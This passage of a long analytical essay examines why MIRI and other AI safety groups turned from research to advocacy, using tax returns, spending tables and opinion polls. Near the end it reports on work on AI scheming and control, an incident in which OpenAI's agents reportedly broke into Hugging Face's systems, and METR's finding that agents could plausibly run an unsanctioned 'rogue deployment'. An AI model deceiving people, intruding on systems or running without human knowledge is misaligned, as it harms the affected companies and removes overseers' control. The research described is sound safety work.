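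In tax law, lobbying means only attempts to influence particular legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to do so, so a book about human extinction usually doesn't count. A 501(c)(3) charity may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. It can choose to have a formula set its lobbying limit at 20% of its first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a maximum of $1 million. A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without such a cap, as long as the lobbying serves its social purpose, but its donors generally can't deduct their gifts.

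These rules matter a lot to ControlAI but mattered much less to MIRI. A 501(c)(3) charity with the $50 million a year that ControlAI's staff hope to raise could spend only $1 million on lobbying. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, lists a limit of $475,435 under the formula and $56,933 of lobbying, less than 1% of MIRI's spending. For 2023 MIRI reported $232,701, a little over half of that year's limit, so it spent more on lobbying in the year before it announced its new strategy than in the year after. It entered zero for lobbying in 2021 and 2022, but it also entered zero for its limit, so it may not have adopted the formula yet.

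### MIRI's spending

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's tax returns from 2010 to 2024. The table adds the audited figures for 2025.

| Year | Spending | Donations and grants received | Net assets at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $6.1M | $4.5M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.7M | $7.6M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $6.8M | $25.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $5.3M | $1.6M | $23.8M |
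| 2023 | $6.9M | $1.2M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $6.5M | $0.6M | $15.2M |
| 2025 | $7.7M | $2.3M | $12.4M |

MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell by 31% over the next two years. This fits MIRI's later statement that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. MIRI did not cut spending for lack of money, since donors gave it more in 2021 than in the previous four years combined.

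MIRI was still starting research projects, though. According to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces parts of the 2022 return, MIRI had 32 employees that year. It formed a new machine learning team to work on an agenda of Soares's, while its research leaders looked for other promising directions. This is further evidence that, until about the time ChatGPT appeared, MIRI expected its next plan to be a research plan.

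The division between research and outreach changed after that. The 2023 figures below come from MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), and the 2026 column is MIRI's projection from December 2025. The audited 2023 total is about $0.2 million higher than the tax return total, apparently because the auditors included donated goods and services.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
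| Research | $5.1M (72%) | $3.2M (50%) | $1.8M (23%) | $2.3M (28%) |
| Outreach | $0.9M (13%) | $1.8M (27%) | $3.8M (50%) | $3.2M (40%) |
| Operations and fundraising | $1.0M (15%) | $1.5M (23%) | $2.1M (27%) | $2.6M (32%) |

In two years MIRI cut its research spending by about two thirds and quadrupled its outreach spending. The 2025 figures exaggerate the lasting change a little, because Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out that year. MIRI's advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000, and its payments to outside contractors for outreach rose from about $100,000 to nearly $1 million. Salaries are a steadier measure, and from 2024 to 2025 research salaries fell from $2.3 million to $1.3 million while outreach salaries rose from $1.4 million to $1.8 million. Some of that shift came from existing staff changing what they did. The communications team of roughly seven people that MIRI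 reported in December 2025 included Soares and Yudkowsky.

The research line, however, understates the change because it includes most of the technical governance team's work. The three publications MIRI listed under research in its 2024 return are about testing AI models and verifying international agreements. By the end of 2025 MIRI described its remaining in-house alignment research as "a small amount". Most of the $2.3 million for 2026 will therefore pay for work on how to enforce a halt. The projection may be low. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024 after projecting $5.6 million, and $7.7 million in 2025 after projecting $7.1 million with only weeks of the year left.

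These figures match what MIRI's leaders wrote. MIRI had the savings to keep its research spending steady, and it would have done so if it were only adding communication to its existing work.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI ended two research programs within a few weeks in 2024. *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced the closure of the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI had started the project in November 2021, offering a bounty of more than $1 million, to build a dataset for training models to reveal more of their inner workings. MIRI's leaders had thought the idea relatively promising but a long shot.

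The other program was agent foundations, the mathematical research that MIRI had made its main work in 2013. In June MIRI announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, came to doubt that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's senior managers considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group for which MIRI would collect donations, an arrangement it already had with AI Impacts. But they decided to part ways, and praised the team for "stellar work".

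Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" his team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He said the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He was applying for grants, had opened a page where readers could pay him monthly, and planned to continue the same research.

Demski's main question was when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety, which comes down to when one intelligence can trust another. This question grew out of the problem about self-rewriting AI that MIRI had brought to its workshops in 2013. Eleven years later the problem was still open, and Demski still thought that confusion about basic concepts was what held AI safety back. He and his former managers disagreed about whether to continue the research, although they agreed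 about how far it had got.

Demski also criticized MIRI's habit of keeping research private. Researchers who work in secret get less feedback, and he had the impression that this slowed them down considerably, contrary to what some of his colleagues believed. Staff had assumed that a good enough finding would lead to something, but he was never clear what. He still thought some research should stay secret, mainly work that could make AI more dangerous. This is the impression of one researcher who had just lost his job, but it is relevant to whether MIRI's leaders made an error of judgment, because they chose the secrecy policy and could have changed it.

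Several readers objected to the closure. One had drafted an open letter arguing that AI might soon speed up theoretical research and that people should have the groundwork ready. Another said a halt is useful because it gives people time to do something, and asked why an organization campaigning for one would not support the research that could be done in that time. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep funding it. The employee thought the team's existence was good overall, and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment research in future.

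MIRI's stated reason for cutting back its research was that the work would take too long, but a halt lasting decades would remove that problem. Its leaders also hoped that smarter humans would one day solve alignment, and those people would presumably want good earlier work to build on. MIRI's position makes sense only if its leaders doubted the research for some reason besides time, or thought that other groups would continue it.

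One reader abandoned an open letter after deciding that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda. Another thought donors who disliked MIRI's politics might now support the mathematical research. But a network formed to support several of the former staff received only small grants, and most of the former staff had to apply for money individually.

MIRI held $19.7 million at the start of 2024, almost three years of spending, so it could easily have afforded to keep the team for a while. Its leaders ended the program because they no longer believed in it, and they had been writing the same about their other research since 2020.

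### Whether donors followed

MIRI had wondered in 2024 whether its research donors would also pay for advocacy. It got a partial answer in December 2025, when it held its first fundraiser since 2019 and set a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched $1.6 million of it. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target but the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser.

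About 350 people gave to the fundraiser. The 155 who had supported MIRI before provided 62% of the money, an average of roughly $7,200 each, and 195 new donors provided the other 38%, roughly $3,500 each. At least some of MIRI's old supporters were therefore willing to fund advocacy, but the figures don't show how many others declined. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counted 4,488 donors since 2000, but many had surely stopped giving before MIRI changed its strategy, and for six years there was no fundraiser to remind them to give.

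Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026. An anonymous donor who had seen MIRI miss its target offered $2.9 million in January, and shortly afterwards Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 donors had given. Moskovitz's fortune had also paid for most of the grants made by Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's largest supporters in its research years. MIRI estimated that the fundraiser and the two gifts had roughly tripled its reserves.

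### Did money drive the change?

The order of events suggests that MIRI did not take up advocacy because it would bring in more money than mathematics. MIRI's best year for donations was 2021, when it was still a research institute. It announced the new strategy in January 2024, and donations that year fell to $0.6 million, the lowest figure in the 15 years of returns that ProPublica has collected. MIRI did not hold a fundraiser that year, and the large gifts came two years after the announcement. Its leaders may have hoped for such gifts all along, but people who change strategy to attract money usually ask for it sooner.

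Falling donations probably did not push MIRI into more popular work, because at the end of 2022 it had enough money for more than four years of spending. Donors had restricted the use of about half of that money, but the unrestricted half alone would have lasted two years.

MIRI's income has also depended heavily on cryptocurrency wealth, which is unrelated to its strategy. Its largest donors include one anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2017, another who gave in 2018 and 2021, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder. MIRI said in 2026 that cryptocurrency donors had given substantially in boom years, and that falling prices may have reduced what it raised in late 2025.

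Money probably mattered more because it gave MIRI's leaders the freedom to change programs. From 2023 to 2025 MIRI spent about $21 million and received about $4 million in donations and grants. It covered most of the difference from savings, which fell by $11.4 million, and from investment returns. People who gave in 2020 and 2021 therefore paid for much of the later advocacy. By 2021 they could read that MIRI's main program had largely failed, so those who were paying attention were presumably backing its leaders' judgment. An institute without savings would have needed to persuade its donors before closing one program and starting another.

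MIRI could have sought more money in 2024 by doing a different kind of research. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, took in $13.6 million that year and spent $8.2 million. The comparison is imperfect because METR's donors might not have trusted MIRI to do such tests. But Lisa Thiergart had argued for more empirical work inside MIRI, so its leaders had heard the case for it and chose to put outreach first.

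CAIS staff were already paying for public explanations of AI risk when Open Philanthropy recommended its 2022 grant. The funder's descriptions did not mention advocacy until 2023, though it may have encouraged advocacy privately before then. CAIS had new research funding in the month ChatGPT came out, so a lack of research funding can't explain the extinction statement. The statement also cost little, since it was one sentence long and mainly needed signatures.

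FLI received its largest windfall in 2021, long before its pause letter, when Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper. FLI was already lobbying in Brussels and opened a new round of research grants that year, so the gift did not mark a switch from research to campaigning. It did allow FLI to campaign on a larger scale. The advertising campaign it began in 2026 could cost up to $8 million, about as much as MIRI expected to spend in total that year.

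ControlAI's funding can't be separated from its strategy, because all its donors have been paying for advocacy from the start. Its staff have a financial interest in the estimate they give donors, a 10% chance of success. They would like to spend $16 million a year on advertising, twice MIRI's entire projected budget for 2026.

Financial pressure is a more plausible explanation at Conjecture, which had to earn money or find investors to survive. As a private company, it did not have to publish how it divided its spending between research, products and policy. If it was running short of money when it closed in 2026, that could explain why Leahy left research when he did, but not why he and Alfour had been demanding a stop to AI development since October 2023, when Conjecture still employed researchers and had investors who might have preferred them to keep quiet.

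## Opinion polls and government records on whether the public mood had changed

Money explains little of the change. The reason the organizations gave most often was that the public and officials became willing to listen in 2023. Polls and government records can test this, though few polls go back far enough. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

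### Worry about AI in general

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results in percentages:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
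| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew has used the same wording since December 2022, but its 2021 question was slightly different. Its June 2026 survey covered 3,488 people and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The December 2022 survey began about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and opinion had barely moved since 2021. By summer 2023 the concerned group had grown by 14 points, so the organizations were right that the public mood changed that year.

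Since then the overall figure has hardly moved, but concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly is low, at 27% of Americans, but higher than in 2023 or 2024 (Gallup, 2026).

Pew's question is about daily life, and many respondents probably had their jobs in mind. In 2026, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked about policies closer to what MIRI and FLI want. Between their 2021 and 2023 surveys, opposition to building AI systems with minds of their own grew, and by 2023, 63% of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. By the time MIRI announced its campaign for a halt in January 2024, a majority of Americans were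 already telling pollsters they agreed with something like it, though agreeing in a survey requires no further commitment.

### Worry about extinction

In April 2015, long before ChatGPT, Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone and asked how worried they were that artificially intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Of these, 44% were very or somewhat worried. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question among 805 adults in the last week of January 2023, 55% were very or somewhat worried, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%. The margin of error in 2023 was 5.7 points, so the rise is probably real.

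Over the same eight years, the share of Monmouth respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% in 2015 to 41% in 2023. Pew's respondents had not become more concerned by December 2022 either. Worry about extinction had therefore grown before general worry jumped, although it is not known when in those eight years it grew. Worry about extinction was about as common among people who had followed AI news closely as among those who had heard little or nothing.

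YouGov, an online polling company, began asking about human extinction from AI in April 2023, just after FLI's pause letter. Of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Critics pointed out that respondents had just read a question quoting the letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then polled 1,000 citizens without that prompt and let them answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. Again, 46% were concerned.

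The second poll also gives reasons not to read too much into that number. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion. When the question named no cause, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. That is lower than the 46% for AI alone, even though anyone afraid that AI will end humanity should also be afraid that humanity will end. Many people seem to call themselves somewhat concerned about any disaster a pollster describes.

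YouGov also tested three wordings of a question about the pause. Support was 57% when it asked only about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 61% when it mentioned the letter, and 60% when it added the arguments of the letter's critics. Max Tegmark could fairly say in 2023 that polls showed support for slowing down.

Concern about extinction didn't keep rising, however. YouGov (2023) found that 43% were concerned in November 2023, among 1,989 adults. A late 2024 poll of 1,110 adults, summarized in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, found 36%. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, among 1,112 citizens. YouGov has no figure from before ChatGPT, so its polls can't show how much opinion changed in early 2023.

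A survey with an open question shows a steadier trend. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The samples are small, about 300 people, and the group wants the share to rise. It also warns that some participants answer carelessly and that the 34% means little on its own. But the open question avoids YouGov's problem because it does not mention AI. By this measure, the link between AI and extinction was becoming more familiar even in the years when fewer people told YouGov that it worried them.

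### How high voters rank the issue

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Because 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, only about 2% did both, which is fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

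The same pattern held at the midterm elections that November. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported a Gallup survey in which the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI, and another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community.

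These figures matter most to ControlAI, whose plan depends on extinction risk becoming one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States. An issue can reach the top ten without many people ranking it first, so this condition could be met. But few voters would now choose a candidate based on extinction risk, and ControlAI has ruled out campaigning against data centers, which many more voters oppose.

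Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks such a gap can close quickly. Until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls understated how much its end would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make people care about AI.

### Experiments on persuasion

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested whether news coverage changes people's minds. Its researchers recruited 350 Americans online, gave each group of 50 a different article or video about extinction risk, and asked the same questions before and after. The resulting paper, *AI X-risk in the News*, counted a participant as more aware if AI appeared in, or moved up, their list of likely causes of extinction. By that measure, 48% of those who read Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* became more aware. Their average estimate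 of the chance of extinction rose by 11 percentage points, the largest rise for any item, and their concern rose by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale.

Yudkowsky's article asked for the most and also changed participants' estimates the most, which gives some support to MIRI's approach to communication. But an article in *The Economist* raised awareness among slightly more participants (52%) and increased concern slightly more. Fox News items raised awareness among only about 30%, and fewer participants trusted Fox, so the outlet may have mattered as much as Yudkowsky's bluntness. With groups of 50, most of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after the reading, when people may give the answer they think the researchers want.

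*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar test at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on his book, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

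People who attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public. Their average answer before the talk was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares also co-wrote the paper on his own event. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts supports ControlAI's view that people who have never heard the argument are easy to persuade. It also supports critics who say that knowledge of the field makes people harder to persuade, though ten experts are too few to establish that.

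Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In their experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), those who read warnings about extinction became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. This supports Hendrycks's reply to CAIS's critics for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention, which are limited in a way that a reader's concern is not.

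### What governments did before and after ChatGPT

Officials had heard of the danger before 2022 but had mostly set it aside. In October 2016, a White House report on the future of AI concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little influence on current policy. Britain's National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, said the government took the long-term risk of unaligned human-level AI seriously, but it proposed no restrictions on building such AI.

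Legislators proposed far more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports 181 AI bills in Congress in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and 191 in state legislatures, a 440% increase. The researchers also surveyed elected officials of US counties, towns and cities, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. The share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

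This is good evidence that officials became more willing to regulate AI, but only weak evidence that they worried about extinction. The risks most of these officials expected were surveillance, misinformation, political polarization, weaker data security and threats to democracy. The new state laws dealt with matters such as privacy, police use of AI and faked images in political advertising.

The US Senate did take up the risk of extinction directly. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held a series of private meetings with invited experts, called the AI Insight Forum, and devoted one to "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Malo Bourgon of MIRI was invited, and his written statement of 29 November (Bourgon, 2023) presented MIRI's case about extinction. He asked for a federal office with the power to license advanced AI, a registry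 of AI chips, and an international coalition whose members, including their armed forces, would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

Bourgon introduced MIRI to the senators as a "research nonprofit" that studies the technical side of the problem. He told them that after more than a decade of research, humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment. Less than six weeks later, he announced that MIRI was turning to advocacy.

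The invitation is evidence of access, but the senators' conclusions are better evidence of what they thought. Their May 2024 policy roadmap gave most prominence to spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation, and it did not propose to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI.

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding and did not mention extinction, but it came closer to the organizations' central claim than any earlier joint statement by governments. Scientists were divided. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when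 AI poses risks today", and answers that there is no reason not to care about both.

### Who changed the mood

Bourgon treated this new receptiveness as something that had happened to MIRI, but some of the evidence he cited (Yudkowsky's interview and article, and CAIS's statement) was the campaigners' own work. If the organizations caused the change themselves, it wasn't an outside event that forced them to adapt.

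The dates suggest that the interview, the article, FLI's letter and the statement did not start public worry about extinction from AI. Monmouth finished polling on 30 January 2023, before any of these appeared, and 55% of Americans already said they were worried. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction set off the boom in AI investment, but prefers a simpler account in which ChatGPT drew interest and money into AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

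For the months after January, nobody can cleanly separate ChatGPT's effect on public opinion from the campaigners'. The jump Pew recorded happened between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that includes the launch of GPT-4 and both open letters. The Observatory's researchers attributed the rise from 7% to 12% to news coverage of ChatGPT, and at least 80% of their April participants had heard of it. But those participants answered within weeks of the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article. Hatz and her colleagues likewise say they can't rule out other influences on the officials they surveyed.

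The campaigners probably had more effect on what people discussed than on how anxious they were. YouGov's first poll on extinction also asked about the pause letter, and the senators chose "doomsday" as a topic after hundreds of prominent people had signed CAIS's one-sentence statement. Without the campaigns, ChatGPT could have led to a year of hearings on cheating in schools and lost jobs. But campaigns alone don't seem able to keep people worried. Concern in YouGov's polls fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, while MIRI, ControlAI and FLI were all campaigning. The Observatory suggests that the recent rise in concern may be due to faster AI progress and the widely reported incidents of AI agents misbehaving in summer 2026.

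It is therefore fair to say that MIRI responded to changed circumstances, since it did little to cause the change and joined in once it was under way. That description fits FLI and CAIS less well. Their letters took advantage of ChatGPT, and the response to the letters then became a reason to do more.

### Whether an earlier campaign could have worked

If the public would have listened in 2016, the organizations that stayed quiet made a mistake, regardless of what changed after ChatGPT. The best evidence that the public would have listened is Monmouth's first poll. In 2015, when only 12% of Americans had heard a lot about AI, 44% were already worried that it could threaten human existence. The poll came out while MIRI was leaving outreach to others. People in the safety community were slow to use such figures, though the 2015 result had been available for nearly eight years when Monmouth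 released its 2023 results. The day after that release, *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), on the site of Katja Grace's group AI Impacts, presented the new results as good news for regulation.

The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion. At Harvard, people new to the subject changed their views most, and before ChatGPT almost everyone was new to it. However, the Observatory's first test was in December 2022, so it can't show how people would have reacted when AI was hardly in the news. People may find an argument about a machine that can hold a conversation easier to believe once they have talked to one.

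Lobbying also had some chance of success before ChatGPT. FLI was one of the groups pressing the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its planned AI Act, and member states were already discussing drafts that did so in 2022. But a halt is a far larger demand than some rules on a class of products. The White House had looked at superintelligence in 2016 and decided it could wait. Even in 2026, when the idea that AI could cause human extinction is familiar and most Americans are concerned about AI, few voters treat it as a priority. Legislators had even less reason to act on it in 2016.

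An earlier campaign for a halt would probably have failed, but it might have left more officials informed when ChatGPT arrived. A stronger criticism of MIRI's judgment is that it does not seem to have checked the public mood. It had time to do so in 2021, when its leaders were looking for a new plan. The Observatory's tests needed only 50 readers per article, so a similar test would have cost MIRI a tiny fraction of its savings.

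## Research organizations that did not become campaigners

In 2023 every AI safety group had the same newly attentive public as MIRI, but several research groups did not become campaigners, which suggests that public attention alone was not enough to cause the change. Four of these groups, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, have published enough about their strategies to allow a comparison.

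ARC and Redwood were doing research before ChatGPT came out. METR began as ARC's evaluations team and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Apollo Research announced its founding on 29 May 2023, the day before CAIS published its statement on extinction.

### Theory as a backup plan

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, which researchers could use to predict what a system will do in untested situations. Its work is the closest of the four to the mathematics that MIRI gave up.

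Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned as its executive director in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He sees ARC as a backup in case existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20 to 30% chance. ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

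Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks few other projects offer as large a reduction.

Malo Bourgon reasoned similarly when MIRI turned to policy, which he considered very unlikely to work but better than the alternatives. ControlAI's staff also gave themselves a 10% chance, in their case of winning a ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year. These figures are mostly judgment, so they can't be used to rank the plans. They show that a research group can stay in research without being confident of success.

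Christiano also expects that if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is wrong in its bet, there is a good chance its staff will know within 6 to 12 months. MIRI took about three years to give up on its 2017 program, and Nate Soares still couldn't say whether the theory or the execution was at fault. According to an ARC post, theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest its writer had seen since 2022. That is an insider's view of the pace, and it gives little indication of how much work remains.

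### Explaining instead of persuading

METR tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, is at least as alarmed as many campaigners. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she would expect most people to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth even a 1% risk of an AI takeover.

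In an online discussion in 2026, Barnes described METR's approach as "boring and neutral and straightforward", meant to explain rather than persuade. She thought political will might be much greater one day, and that METR could then help governments respond sensibly. This strategy depends on campaigners or events to create that political will.

A drawback of neutrality is that it can discourage criticism of AI companies. Barnes listed the wish to be "neutral experts rather than an advocacy group" among the main reasons why researchers and AI company employees, including herself, held back such criticism. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had complained about much the same reticence in 2023. METR does protect its independence in other ways. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free access to their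 models.

METR also had its own policy idea, responsible scaling policies, and published its case for them in September 2023, a month before Leahy and Alfour attacked them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a collaborator who helped develop the idea explained that the goal was to make companies hurry to build protections. A company that had said it was unsafe to train a model with certain abilities without certain protections would have a strong reason to build them. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes described METR's work as mostly evaluations, with some policy work on these commitments. By February 2025, METR could list safety policies from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

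In 2026 a critic argued that this had been the wrong choice. The critic said the safety community had to decide in 2023 between asking governments to slow AI down directly and asking for conditional promises, and it put most of its people and money into the promises. Companies and governments then failed to make binding commitments. The collaborator answered that there had been too little political will for anyone's proposals, including a pause, and that testing models and matching safeguards to the results had changed how companies behave. The collaborator also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one, because it would have reduced the danger very little and denied researchers the chance to learn from more capable models.

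The critic was too harsh in calling conditional commitments dead, since several companies had written them down. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and the essay that started the argument explained one such revision. The critic's preferred alternative had not succeeded either, since no government had paused AI development.

### Pessimism that led to more research

Apollo Research studies scheming, which its chief executive, Hobbhahn, defined in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the staff wrote that they expected future models to be much harder to align than current ones. Studying how scheming arises during training became their first priority, and testing today's models became their second because such tests can't show what the next generation will do.

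MIRI's leaders had also concluded that their main work wouldn't give them what they needed, but Apollo's staff responded by choosing a new research question. Apollo's staff also had a financial reason to stay in the field. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It had raised money from investors to sell tools that monitor AI agents, and its staff expected safety to become a large market.

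Redwood mainly studies AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it is working against its developers. Someone who shares MIRI's doubts about alignment can still think this worth doing, because it doesn't assume that the system has the right goals. MIRI's leaders apparently did, since Bourgon wrote in January 2024 that they often directed researchers to Redwood. Control methods gain time, but Christiano expects them to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognize a malicious action even after it is pointed out.

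### Closer to governments and companies

None of the four stayed out of policy, as their work by autumn 2026 shows:

| Group | Work with governments | Work with AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | Christiano advises governments, and spends one day a week at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Christiano advises developers |
| Redwood Research | Advises governments, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on how developers could show that their safeguards hold | Advises companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
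| METR | Comments on proposed US rules since June 2023, and technical help for the European AI Office | Reviews companies' risk reports and tests their internal monitoring |
| Apollo Research | A governance team and a Washington office, planned for June 2026 | Six evaluators in a four-month pilot at OpenAI |

Apollo's staff said they were opening the Washington office because the US government had become much more interested in their work. Like MIRI, they were responding to changed circumstances, but they also planned to increase their research.

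Congress also sought out the researchers. On 30 September 2026, Hobbhahn and METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why developers shouldn't pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Two weeks before the hearing, Ajeya Cotra of METR was due to brief senators privately alongside FLI's Max Tegmark and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

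METR's findings can be as frightening as the campaigners' warnings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk report for which its staff studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Those companies would probably not give the same access to an organization that wanted governments to shut down their main projects.

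The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Testimony and requests like these are attempts to influence governments and companies, so there is no sharp line between such groups and the campaigners. Their requests do differ, since METR asks for outside access to AI systems and the evidence about them, while MIRI asks for an end to AI development.

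ChatGPT and later events therefore brought all these organizations closer to government, including those that had not lost faith in research. Some organizations also campaigned without losing that faith. CAIS lobbied while running a research program, and Leahy was hopeful about Conjecture's technical work when he began advising ControlAI. But MIRI both added a campaign and cut research that it could have afforded to keep, and changed circumstances alone don't explain that cut.

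### Objections to MIRI's turn

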